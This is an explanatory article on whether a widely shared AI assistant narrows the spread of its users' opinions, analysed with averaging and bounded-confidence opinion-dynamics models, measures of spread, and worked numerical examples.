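# Does a shared AI assistant narrow the range of its users' opinions? A test using bounded-confidence models

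## The question and how the spread of opinion is measured

Opinion homogenisation is a fall in the spread of a population's opinions on an issue. Those opinions can converge on a mistaken view as well as a correct one. The field of opinion dynamics, which studies how views change as people influence one another, has had mathematical models of this process since the 1950s. AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in conversation, are a new case because a very large number of people now take their questions to the same few sources. If an assistant frames an issue in the same way for everyone who asks, its users' views might drift together, stay roughly where they were, or settle into separate camps. The outcome depends largely on how people respond to a view that differs from their own. Bounded-confidence models, in which people average only with views close to theirs,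 can be used to work out the consequences.

The audience is large enough for the question to matter. Adam Fry of OpenAI said that its assistant, ChatGPT, had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, as Schwartz reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). The audience is also concentrated in a few assistants. In October 2026, ChatGPT (55.7%), Google's Gemini (24.2%) and Anthropic's Claude (11.5%) together took about 91% of the web traffic to generative-AI sites. Those shares come from the traffic-analysis firm Similarweb, as reported in a Taiwanese news article, 林 (2026), *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, and they exclude phone apps, which account for a good deal of Gemini's use. Far fewer people than these totals consult an assistant about any one public issue. Roughly one in eight people online open ChatGPT in a given week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit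 its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), but for everything from code to medical questions.

### Opinions as numbers, influence as averaging

To tell whether people's views have moved closer together, we need to measure how far apart they are. Modellers therefore write a person's opinion on one issue as a number, x. Survey researchers do much the same. *Opinion dynamics*, a long review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which respondents place themselves between 0 (European unification has already gone too far) and 10 (it should go further). Theorists usually prefer a scale from 0 to 1, which changes only the units, so 2 out of 10 becomes 0.2. A single number leaves out a person's reasons and how their view on one issue relates to their views on others, but it lets us calculate the distance between two people's opinions. For example,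 someone at 2 and someone at 5 on the survey scale are 3 points apart.

The simplest account of influence is that people average. The social psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956, and in 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it the general form that now carries his name. DeGroot had in mind a panel of experts, each with a different probability estimate, who need to arrive at a common one. In each round every member replaces his or her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions in the group:

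xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j's view. A person may also give weight to their own current view, and each person's weights add up to 1.

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, illustrate the rule with three people in a row. The middle person listens to both neighbours, the outer two listen only to the middle one, and each person gives their own opinion the same weight as each opinion they hear. If they start at 2, 5 and 8, they move to 3.5, 5 and 6.5 after one round and to 4.25, 5 and 5.75 after two. The distances halve each round, and everyone approaches 5. The final opinion also depends on who sits where, because it is a weighted mean of the starting opinions, with weight 3/7 for the middle person and 2/7 for each of the others. If the person who holds 8 sits in the middle instead,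 the group settles at about 5.4, although the starting average is still 5.

Averaging leads to agreement under mild conditions. It is enough that everyone gives some weight to their own current view and that at least one person's opinion reaches all the others, directly or through intermediaries. One participant who never changes position, and whose opinion reaches everyone, brings the whole group to that position. Two such participants with different positions keep the group divided, and the others end up somewhere between them.

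The worry about homogenisation arises when an assistant takes the place of the person who never moves. Under plain averaging, if every user gave even a little weight to an assistant with one fixed position, they would all eventually come to share its view. The size of the weight affects only how long this takes. *Opinion dynamics* (Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues, 2016) reviews a family of models that treat mass media in the same way, as a participant in the discussion whose opinion never changes.

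As a prediction about real societies this is too strong. People who read the same newspapers and talk to one another go on disagreeing for decades, and the psychologist Robert Abelson made a standing problem of that fact in the 1960s: if influence draws people together, why do communities stay divided? Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, offered one answer. Whatever gave people their first opinion (their interests, their upbringing, their place in the group) does not stop acting on them once they start to listen to others. In the form now standard, the rule is

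xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

where λᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, is the person's susceptibility to influence and xᵢ(0) is the opinion he or she started with. With λ = 1 for everyone this is DeGroot's rule again. With λ = 0 nobody moves. If the three people in a row all have λ = 1/2, they go from 2, 5 and 8 to 3, 5 and 7 and stay there. Their differences shrink by a third and then stop shrinking, however long they talk.

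Proskurnikov and Tempo also work through a case that more closely resembles a population with an assistant. Four people start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the one at 0.6 never moves. When the other three have no attachment to their first opinions, they all finish at 0.6. When each of them gives their first opinion the same weight as their own view in the conversation (between 0.21 and 0.29), they finish at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67. They end up much closer together than they started, and closer to the fixed participant, but they still disagree. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that this model, unlike many of its rivals, has support from experiments with small and medium-sized groups. That is some reason to take lasting attachment seriously, though a discussion among a handful of people differs greatly from a billion private conversations with a machine.

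Both rules keep the weights fixed. Friedkin and Johnsen treat the case of one listener and one participant who never moves. Because the weights are fixed, the listener ends up closing the same fraction of the original gap, whatever its size, so somebody who starts 8 points away moves four times as far as somebody who starts 2 points away. People may not behave like this, because a view very far from their own may have less effect than a nearby one, or none.

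### A shift in the average and a fall in the spread

A mean shift and homogenisation can each happen without the other. If the three people at 2, 5 and 8 move to 3, 6 and 9, the average opinion rises by 1 point (a mean shift) and the differences between them stay the same. If they move instead to 3.5, 5 and 6.5, the differences between them halve (homogenisation) and the average stays at 5.

Persuasion experiments usually report a mean shift, which is how many points closer participants moved, on average, to the position a chatbot argued for. A mean shift does not by itself show homogenisation. Suppose three people start at 2, 5 and 8, and their average rises by 1 point. They may each have moved by 1 point, to 3, 6 and 9, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. They may each have closed a quarter of the distance to a source at 9, ending at 3.75, 6 and 8.25, which makes the differences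 a quarter smaller. Or the person at 2 may not have moved while the other two, already more sympathetic, went to 6 and 10, which makes the differences a third larger. To tell whether the range of opinion narrowed, one has to know who moved, and in particular whether the people who started far from the source moved more or less than those who started near it.

The ends of the scale can also hide differences of opinion. If people at 7, 8 and 9 all become 3 points more favourable, they are all recorded as 10 because the scale stops there, although they may still disagree about how far to go.

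### Four measures that can disagree

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, and "spread" means that here unless another measure is named. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the opinions 2, 5 and 8, the squared distances are 9, 0 and 9, their average is 6, and the standard deviation is about 2.4. For 3.5, 5 and 6.5 it is about 1.2. On a scale from 0 to 10, the largest possible value is 5, when half the population is at each end. Opinions scattered evenly along the whole scale give about 2.9.

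Another measure is the range, the distance between the highest and lowest opinions, which depends on only two people. Researchers can also count clusters, which are groups that have converged on one opinion and no longer influence other groups. If people belong to parties, researchers can compare the parties' average opinions.

A small invented population shows how these can differ. Party A has four members, at 0, 2, 4 and 6, and party B has four, at 4, 6, 8 and 10. In one possible future, all of A gathers at 2.5 and all of B at 7.5. In another, six people gather at 5 while one member of A stays at 0 and one member of B stays at 10.

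| | Start | Two camps | One centre with holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Range | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Number of different opinions | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Gap between party averages | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average distance between two people | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The standard deviation of opinion has fallen by exactly the same amount in both futures. But in the two-camps future, the party averages have moved further apart, so the same eight people are more divided by that measure even though the standard deviation correctly shows convergence. In the future with holdouts, the range has not changed, although most of the population has come to agree.

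Counting opinions also has a weakness, since an opinion held by one person counts as much as one held by many. Starnini and colleagues describe a correction that political scientists use for counting parties. The effective number of opinions is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each opinion's share of the population. Two equal camps give 2. The centre with its two holdouts gives about 1.7, which fits that case better than a count of 3.

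No agreed measure settles such conflicts. Researchers agree that polarisation is lowest when everyone is at one point and highest when two equal halves are at opposite ends, but they have no standard way to rank the distributions in between. It makes sense to report the standard deviation together with something that would reveal separate camps.

Extremeness must be measured separately from spread, as the average distance of opinions from the neutral point of the scale. If everyone's opinion is at 10, the population is as extreme as possible but has no spread.

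### Holding, saying and writing

These calculations assume that opinions are known, but researchers only have questionnaire answers, posts, votes or essays, and people do not always say what they think. They may overstate a view, for instance as a bargaining position, or soften it because the topic is taboo or everyone around them seems to disagree. When many people keep an unpopular view to themselves, the result of a secret ballot can be surprising. An assistant could therefore make its users' public statements more uniform, by teaching them which wordings sound reasonable, while their private convictions stay as varied as before.

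Wording can converge even more easily. Two people on opposite sides of a dispute over a local tax may both ask an assistant to tidy up their letters to the council, and both letters may come back with the same structure and much of the same vocabulary. A comparison of the texts would find less variety, although the two people still disagree about the tax. Texts cannot be usefully averaged, so they have no standard deviation in the ordinary sense. The average distance between pairs still works if there is a way to score how different two texts are, but what it measures depends on whether the score responds to style or to the writer's position. A fall in the variety of writing does not show that beliefs have converged without further argument or data.

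Three expectations about how AI assistants affect people's opinions are hard to reconcile. The first is that assistants make people think alike, a risk that Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) raise in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. The second is that assistants move people from extreme positions toward moderate ones. The third is that assistants agree with each user, and so keep people as far apart as before.

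If assistants make people think alike, the standard deviation of opinions should fall among those who use them, wherever on the scale the assistant's own position lies. If assistants pull people away from the extremes, extremeness should fall. The spread would then narrow in a population with people at both ends of the scale, but it could widen in a group that began clustered at 9 and 10 if only some members moderated. If assistants agree with each user, the spread of the opinions people hold should stay the same or grow, even as the letters to the council sound increasingly alike.

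## How opinions cluster when people listen only to similar views

Bounded-confidence models replace the fixed weights of DeGroot's rule with weights that depend on the current distance between two people's opinions. People average their opinions with any that lie within a certain distance of their own, the confidence bound ε, and ignore the rest. This gives a less obvious answer to Abelson's question about lasting disagreement than attachment to first opinions does. A population that starts with no gaps in its range of opinions can split into camps simply because its members keep compromising with people who hold similar views.

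### Two ways to average with like-minded people

The philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause developed one version in the late 1990s. An older model of expert committees, by Lehrer and Wagner, had members average one another's opinions with weights that reflected competence. As Hegselmann's project page at the University of Bayreuth recounts, Lehrer and Wagner had not said much about how to assign those weights. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), let closeness of opinion decide. Everyone moves at the same moment to the plain average of all opinions within ε of their own, their own included:

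xᵢ(t + 1) = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ xⱼ(t), summed over every j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

Here nᵢ is the number of people within a distance ε of person i, including i. With ε = 0.25, a person with opinion 0.4 listens to everyone between 0.15 and 0.65 and gives each the same weight.

In the other common version people meet two at a time. Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and others devised it during a European project on farming and the environment, with farmers in mind who were deciding whether to change their practices. Each step picks two people at random. If their opinions differ by less than ε, both move:

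xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + μ(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))
xⱼ(t + 1) = xⱼ(t) + μ(xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t))

When two people meet, each moves toward the other's opinion by a fraction μ of the gap between them, provided that gap is smaller than a cut-off ε. Otherwise neither moves. The fraction μ lies between 0 and 0.5. Two people at 0.2 and 0.4 who influence each other both move to 0.3 if μ = 0.5, and to 0.22 and 0.38 if μ = 0.1. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), justified the cut-off by assuming that people who disagree too much don't bother to discuss the matter, whether from lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (2008), also interpret ε as a person's uncertainty, since someone who is unsure will consider a wider range of views.

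Under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, the two people move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the rule itself cannot shift the population's average opinion as long as everyone has the same bound. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, the average can drift without any outside influence, because someone with many neighbours gives each a small weight, while someone with a single neighbour gives that neighbour a weight of one half. Lorenz (2007) points out in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, a survey of both models, that this average is certain to stay constant only if opinions start out symmetrical around it.

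### Local agreement and overall spread

Suppose five people hold opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.25. The people at 0.1 and 0.2 are within ε of each other, so both move to 0.15. The people at 0.8 and 0.9 both move to 0.85 for the same reason. The person at 0.5 has nobody else within ε and stays there. After that nobody moves again, because neighbouring groups are 0.35 apart. Random meetings in pairs lead to the same result, in one meeting per pair if μ = 0.5 and gradually if μ is smaller.

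The five opinions have merged into three clusters, with complete agreement within each. Yet the standard deviation has fallen only about 1%, from 0.316 to 0.313. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of the variation within groups and the variation between the groups' averages. When the members of a group compromise without shifting their average, they remove only the variation within that group. The five people started with a variance of 0.1, of which only 0.002 was within the two pairs, so agreement within the pairs could not have reduced the variance by more than 0.002.

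A somewhat wider bound leads to consensus instead. With ε = 0.33, the people at 0.2 and 0.8 can each hear the person in the middle, so they start to move inward. The people at 0.1 and 0.9 follow, and after four rounds all five hold the opinion 0.5, with a standard deviation of zero.

### Why an unbroken population splits

The five people had gaps between them from the start, but a population without gaps can also split. If six people hold opinions at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and ε = 0.2, each person can just hear those next to them, so influence could in principle pass from one end of the row to the other.

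| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.767 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.411 | 0.589 | 0.739 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.288 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.712 | 0.774 |
| 5 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.379 | 0.621 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.666 |

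At first only the people at the two ends move. B, C, D and E each have one neighbour above and one below at equal distances, so the average of the three opinions is the one they already hold. A and F have a neighbour on one side only, so they move inward, closer to B and E. The effect reaches the middle by round 4, when C can hear two people below (A and B) and only one above (D), so C moves down. D can hear E and F above and only C below, so D moves up. C and D are then 0.24 apart, which is more than ε, and they no longer influence each other. In the next round A, B and C come to share one opinion, and D, E and F another.

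Here the standard deviation falls by half, from 0.34 to 0.17, whereas it barely changed in the five-person case. So we cannot tell whether opinions have become much more uniform if we know only that separate clusters have formed.

The number of people also matters. Five people at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with the same spacing and bound, all end up at 0.5, because the person in the middle is pulled equally from both sides and stays there. In longer rows spaced exactly ε apart, three people break away from each end after every fifth round. Krause presented this result in a 2022 lecture.

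Hegselmann and Krause saw the same sequence with 50 evenly spaced opinions and ε = 0.2. Opinions at the extremes moved inward and bunched together. These denser regions then drew in people from sparser parts of the scale. People just above the midpoint moved up, those just below it moved down, and the population split in the sixth round. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule, such a split is permanent. Random starting positions make the process less orderly, because some parts of the scale happen to be more crowded and start attracting people immediately. Deffuant and colleagues describe the same effect under their own rule when ε is small. Any local concentration of opinion grows by drawing people from its surroundings, until there are narrow peaks with almost no one between them.

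### How many clusters, and when there is only one

In one series of runs, Hegselmann and Krause started 625 simulated people with the same set of random opinions each time and varied only ε. The people ended with 38 different opinions at ε = 0.01, formed two camps at 0.15, and reached consensus at 0.25. Each run settled in fewer than 15 rounds.

Under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, the number of large clusters is approximately 1/(2ε), rounded down. Deffuant and colleagues derive this from the spacing between clusters. If each cluster draws in everyone within ε on either side, neighbouring clusters must be at least 2ε apart and the outermost ones at least ε from the ends of the scale. Each cluster therefore takes up a stretch of length 2ε, and at most 1/(2ε) of them fit between 0 and 1. That gives five clusters for ε = 0.1 and two for ε = 0.2. The count leaves out small groups that remain near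 the ends, which can hold a few percent of the population. Lorenz's survey describes these groups as a regular product of the rule, although they often do not appear in simulations with small populations.

According to Lorenz, a single dominant cluster appears once ε exceeds about 0.27 under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule and about 0.19 under the Hegselmann-Krause rule. On a survey scale from 0 to 10, these are differences of 2.7 and 1.9 points. The figures hold for a very large population spread evenly over the whole scale, in which everyone has the same ε and anyone can hear anyone else. Under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, small groups can remain at the ends of the scale even when ε exceeds 0.27, and ε may have to be as large as 0.5 for everyone to agree.

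Changing these conditions changes the thresholds. If people can hear only a limited number of acquaintances, however large the population grows, the Hegselmann-Krause threshold is near 0.5 in simulations instead of 0.2. Consensus also needs a wider bound if people must be close on several unrelated issues at once to listen to each other. The method of calculation has some effect too. A computation for the Hegselmann-Krause rule that treats time as continuous and divides the scale into 1,000 intervals instead of 1,001 gives a threshold of about 0.22. Nearly all of these results start from a population with evenly spread opinions, which few real populations resemble.

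Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, found that widening the bound can sometimes turn consensus into division. Populations reach consensus, though very slowly, in a range of ε below the one that produces two camps. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, conceded that the 2002 paper had missed this. That paper had described a smooth passage from many opinions to two and then to one, but the transitions are in fact "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". For each set of starting opinions, only a finite number of values of ε make a difference, so Hegselmann could go through all of them, using exact fractions because the slightest rounding error can change the result. In some cases a population that agrees at one value of ε splits at a larger one. Larger bounds still tend to produce fewer clusters, and eventually only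 one, but near a threshold this tendency does not reliably predict the outcome.

### Unequal bounds, changing bounds and chance

People surely differ in how much disagreement they will tolerate, and a few tolerant people can have a large effect. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 200 people, 192 with a bound of 0.2 and eight with a bound of 0.4. Two camps formed near 0.35 and 0.75, as expected from the majority's bound. But the eight could hear both camps. They stayed near the middle and drew members of each camp slightly inward whenever they met. After about 12,000 meetings, the camps were close enough to hear each other, and they merged. Lorenz reports a more surprising result: a mixture of people with bounds of 0.11 and 0.22 reaches consensus, although either bound would be far too small to produce it if everyone had that bound.

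However, the final agreement may be far from the original average. Open-minded people move toward closed-minded ones, who hardly move in return, so a chance imbalance early on can move the whole population to one side. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) shows a run with 100 people, including five closed-minded extremists at each end of the scale. Every moderate finished at the same extreme, although the starting positions favoured neither end. The standard deviation fell a great deal while opinions became more extreme.

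Bounds may also change with experience, and the result depends on how they change. Li, Luo and Porter (2023), in *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds*, gave each pair of people its own bound, which grows when they compromise and shrinks when they meet but don't compromise. Across a variety of social networks, this produced fewer large clusters than a fixed bound, though it took longer. Weisbuch and colleagues assumed instead that people become surer of themselves as they hear more opinions, so their bounds shrink. Their simulated population started with a bound of 0.5, which would normally bring everyone together, but people stopped listening to each other before they had fully converged. Most ended in two clusters, at 0.42 and 0.60, with many stragglers elsewhere.

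If people's opinions also change slightly at random, through private experience or error, members of separate clusters eventually come within ε of each other and the clusters merge. Flache and colleagues report this from several studies. In another case they report, people occasionally jump to a random point anywhere on the scale. Some land between two clusters and help to join them, while others land near one cluster and replenish it, and at intermediate rates of jumping the clusters persist. Stable disagreement under bounded confidence therefore depends on assumptions about random changes of opinion, which the basic rules leave out.

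### Do people behave this way?

The psychological case for a bound draws partly on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs, and partly on social judgement theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961. In that theory, a view very close to your own barely moves you because you already accept it, a view very far away barely moves you because you reject it, and views in between move you most. The Deffuant-Weisbuch rule has roughly this shape. A person moves by μ times the disagreement, so the movement grows steadily up to ε and then drops to zero. Such a sudden drop is psychologically implausible, but this may not matter much, because Lorenz found broadly similar results in variants where influence fades gradually.

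Laboratory evidence supports parts of this picture. Flache and colleagues cite experiments by Moussaïd and colleagues (2013) as a sign that confident people resist views far from their own more than unsure people do. This fits the reading of ε as uncertainty and suggests that the bound varies between people and between issues. Chacoma and Zanette used questionnaires to study how people's opinions and confidence changed, then built a model from the answers. As Li and colleagues note, their model lets confidence change over time but is not a bounded-confidence model.

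The bound has two alternatives. In the older averaging models, people move toward any view they hear, however distant. In models with repulsion, they move toward nearby views and away from distant ones. Flache and colleagues illustrate repulsion by replacing the fixed fraction μ with μ(1 − 2d), where d is the distance between the two opinions, so attraction turns into repulsion at d = 0.5. Suppose somebody at 0.1 talks to somebody at 0.9, with μ = 0.1. Under plain averaging, the person at 0.1 moves to 0.18. With a bound of 0.25 they stay at 0.1, and with repulsion they move to about 0.05. In the long run, repulsion can split the population into two camps at opposite ends of the scale.

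If the same person talks to somebody at 0.3, all three rules raise that person's opinion to 0.12 or slightly less. Experiments on people who nearly agree therefore cannot separate the rules. They have to be told apart at large distances, where the findings conflict. Influence usually seems to move people toward each other, according to Flache and colleagues, but some experiments have found growing differences, and nobody has established which conditions produce which result. Group discussions pose a further problem for bounded confidence. Groups sometimes end up more extreme than any of their members were at the start, but averaging, with or without a bound, cannot take anyone outside the original range.

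Evidence from everyday life is harder to interpret. Weisbuch and colleagues point to contracts between landlords and tenant farmers, which in both Illinois and India cluster at simple shares such as half and half or one third and two thirds. The model produces such clusters, but people might also settle on those shares because they are easy to agree on and remember. A more general difficulty is that people mostly talk to others like themselves, whom they met at the same schools and workplaces. Distant views would then have little effect on them even if they were willing to listen, because they would seldom hear any. This distinction matters for an assistant that anyone can consult, because a reluctance to listen could limit its influence but segregated social circles would not.

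The standard way to estimate ε from records of who talked to whom and how their opinions changed is to choose the values of ε and the convergence rate, μ, that make the recorded changes most probable. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) reports that the estimate of ε is biased in small samples but approaches the true value as data accumulate, while the estimate of μ stays biased. When researchers estimate both together, several different pairs of values can look like the best answer. These problems would arise even if people followed the model's rule exactly. The method could also return a value of ε when people follow some other rule, and that value would mean very little.

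### Are the models too simple to predict anything?

One objection to these models is that real people have reasons, loyalties and memories, so a single number with a cut-off cannot predict what they will do. Many of the modellers largely accept this. Flache and colleagues, several of whom helped create the models, concluded in 2017 that the field still could not reliably explain or predict particular cases of opinion change, and that little had improved since a 2009 review found the same. They added that small and seemingly harmless changes in assumptions can profoundly alter the results. The work of connecting models to data was still unfinished in 2026, when Starnini and colleagues listed it among the field's emerging frontiers, though they also described a surge in large-scale behavioural data.

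Modellers reply that their models are meant to show how conversations could produce a given pattern of opinion. A survey can record that a country has become more divided, but not which conversations would have produced that result, and intuition is a poor guide when thousands of people influence one another at once. Even in the six-person row, few people would guess that neighbours who only ever compromise will end up in two groups that no longer listen to each other. Li and colleagues argue that writing down a rule also forces researchers to state their assumptions clearly. Other people can then see which assumption a conclusion depends on, and test it.

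This defence works better for conditional claims than for forecasts. The thresholds depend so much on starting opinions, networks and chance that a guess that a country's ε is 0.2 would not justify predicting that it will split into two camps. It is much safer to say that, if people ignore distant views, complete agreement among neighbours can leave most of the overall spread in place, since this follows from arithmetic and does not need a precise value of ε. Whether people do ignore distant views is a question of fact, and Flache and colleagues warn that the answer may differ between settings. They cite evidence, for instance, that influence is stronger face to face than through a computer. Researchers therefore cannot simply take the distance curve for AI assistants (the relation between how far a user starts from the assistant's position and how far that user moves) from studies of people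 talking to each other.

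## What a single constant source does to such a population

The simplest way to add an AI assistant to these models is as a constant source, fixed at a position m like the participant who never moves under DeGroot's rule. Its effect on the spread of opinions depends on whom it influences and whether it gives everyone the same position. It might influence only people whose opinions lie within ε of m, it might influence everyone, or it might give each person a version that leans toward their own view.

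### One exposure

Suppose someone with opinion x reads an answer that reflects position m and closes a fraction a of the gap. That fraction is the source's pull. The new opinion is

x′ = x + a(m − x) = (1 − a)x + am

With m = 0.5 and a = 0.2, a person at 0.1 moves to 0.18 and a person at 0.9 moves to 0.82. If everyone has the same exposure, we can take any two people and subtract one new opinion from the other:

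x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ = (1 − a)(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The two am terms cancel, so every distance between people shrinks in the same proportion, and the new standard deviation is 1 − a times the old one. A source at the far end of the scale therefore narrows the spread as much as one in the middle. The source's position affects only the shift in the mean, which is a(m − x̄), where x̄ is the average opinion before the exposure.

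An assistant can also move its answer toward the user's view. Call the amount of this tailoring s, so that a user with opinion x gets an answer at (1 − s)m + sx. With s = 0 everyone gets the same answer, and with s = 1 each user gets his or her own opinion back. The gap between user and answer is now (1 − s)(m − x), and the user closes a fraction a of that:

x′ = x + a(1 − s)(m − x)

The standard deviation therefore becomes 1 − a(1 − s) times its old value. If a = 0.2, an untailored source (s = 0) lowers it by 20%, and a source with s = 0.75 lowers it by 5%.

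Most assistants reach only part of the population on any one issue. Let r be the share they reach, for now a random share, and write b for a(1 − s). If σ² is the variance before the exposure, then

new variance = σ²[1 − rb(2 − b)] + r(1 − r)b²(m − x̄)²

The first term falls as r grows because listeners' opinions move closer together while everyone else's stay the same. The second term appears because the listeners' average opinion has moved away from that of the people who heard nothing. This term is zero if the source is at the average opinion, and the standard deviation then falls by a fraction of about rb when b is small. For example, an assistant that reaches a tenth of the population with a pull of 0.02 and tailors its answers halfway would lower the standard deviation by about 0.1%.

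When the source sits far from the average, the second term can outweigh the first. For example, suppose a population has an average opinion of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a random tenth of it consults an untailored source at 0.9 with a pull of 0.5. The standard deviation rises to 0.13, although every listener moves toward the same point. Partial use of a common source can therefore widen the range of opinion.

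Small effects might add up over many conversations. Kurz and Rambau (2014), in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, show that if a lone listener gives the source the same weight a every time, the gap between their opinions shrinks to (1 − a)ᵏ of its original size after k exposures. With a = 0.02, 35 exposures would halve it. But this assumes that nothing draws people back between exposures. If they stay attached to their first opinions, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, repeated exposure lowers the standard deviation of opinions only to (1 − λ)/(1 − λ + λa) of its starting value, however often people consult the source. With a = 0.02 and a susceptibility λ of 0.9, the total fall is 15%. With λ = 0.5, it is 2%. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations could therefore overstate the long-run effect many times over.

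### Who listens matters more than how strong the source is

Suppose opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.289. The source sits at 0.5 and has a pull of 0.5, meaning that each listener moves halfway towards it. If everyone listens, the standard deviation halves. If only people within 0.2 of the source listen, those between 0.3 and 0.7 move and the standard deviation falls by 2.4%.

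That is a surprisingly small change, given that 40% of the population has moved halfway to the source. It is small because the variance depends on squared distances from the mean, and the people within 0.2 of the centre contribute only 6.4% of it. Even a source strong enough to bring all of them to exactly 0.5 would reduce the standard deviation by only 3.3%. A source that everyone heard could achieve the same reduction with a pull of 0.033.

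We can also hold the number of listeners fixed at 40% and change only who they are.

| Who listens (m = 0.5, a = 0.5) | Share of population | Fall in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People within 0.2 of the source | 40% | 2.4% |
| A random selection | 40% | 16% |
| The people furthest from the source | 40% | 36% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% |

The range of opinions depends most on the users whose opinions are furthest from the assistant's, but under bounded confidence these users ignore the assistant because its opinion is too far from their own.

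If people listen only to opinions within ε of their own, the source's position also affects the spread. Pineda and Buendía (2014), in *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, placed a mass medium at 1, the top of the scale. When their simulated people interacted only with the medium, the share who ended up at its position equalled ε. So if opinions start evenly spread and ε = 0.3, three tenths of the population moves to 1 and everyone else stays where they were, which raises the standard deviation from 0.289 to 0.343.

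Tailoring has an unexpected effect here. It weakens the pull on each listener, but it also brings the answer closer to people who would have rejected the original. If users judge the answer in front of them, and not the position it started from, they accept it whenever (1 − s) times their distance from m is at most ε. For evenly spread opinions, with m = 0.5, a = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, one exposure gives these results:

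| Tailoring (s) | Who accepts the answer | Fall in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 12% |
| 0.6 | Everyone | 20% |
| 0.8 | Everyone | 10% |
| 1 | Everyone | None |

An assistant that partly tailors its answers to each user's views could thus homogenise opinion much more than one that gives everyone the same answer. Tailoring protects the variety of views only when it is nearly complete. This depends on the confidence bound, because if people already listen to views at any distance from their own, tailoring can only reduce the homogenising effect.

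### A source among people who talk to each other

So far people have moved only in response to the source. In a real population they also influence each other, and the two influences together can have a larger effect than either alone. In the earlier example with ε = 0.25 and no source, five people at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 formed three clusters, at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85.

A source at 0.5 changes nothing if people hear it only when their opinions are within ε of it. The only person that close already holds that opinion, and the others are at least 0.3 away, so the two pairs merge as before.

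Now suppose all five give the source a weight of 0.2, whatever their distance from it, and give the remaining 0.8 to the average of the opinions within ε of their own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = a·m + (1 − a) × (average opinion within ε of xᵢ)

| Round | Low pair | Middle | High pair | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.276 | 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.200 |
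| 3 | 0.381 | 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first two rounds the low pair can hear only each other and the source, which moves them to 0.22 and then to 0.276. They are now 0.224 from the person in the middle and start to listen to that person too, which moves them to 0.381 in round 3. The two pairs are then 0.239 apart, close enough to hear each other directly, so in round 4 everyone averages the same five opinions and arrives at 0.5. If everyone had heard only the source, 41% of the original standard deviation would have remained after four rounds.

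If the source disappears after round 2, the five still agree by round 5, because by then each pair can hear the person in the middle. If it disappears after round 1, the pairs stay at 0.22 and 0.78 permanently. A brief common influence can therefore have a lasting effect if it brings separate groups within range of each other. An experiment that measures people one at a time would miss most of that effect.

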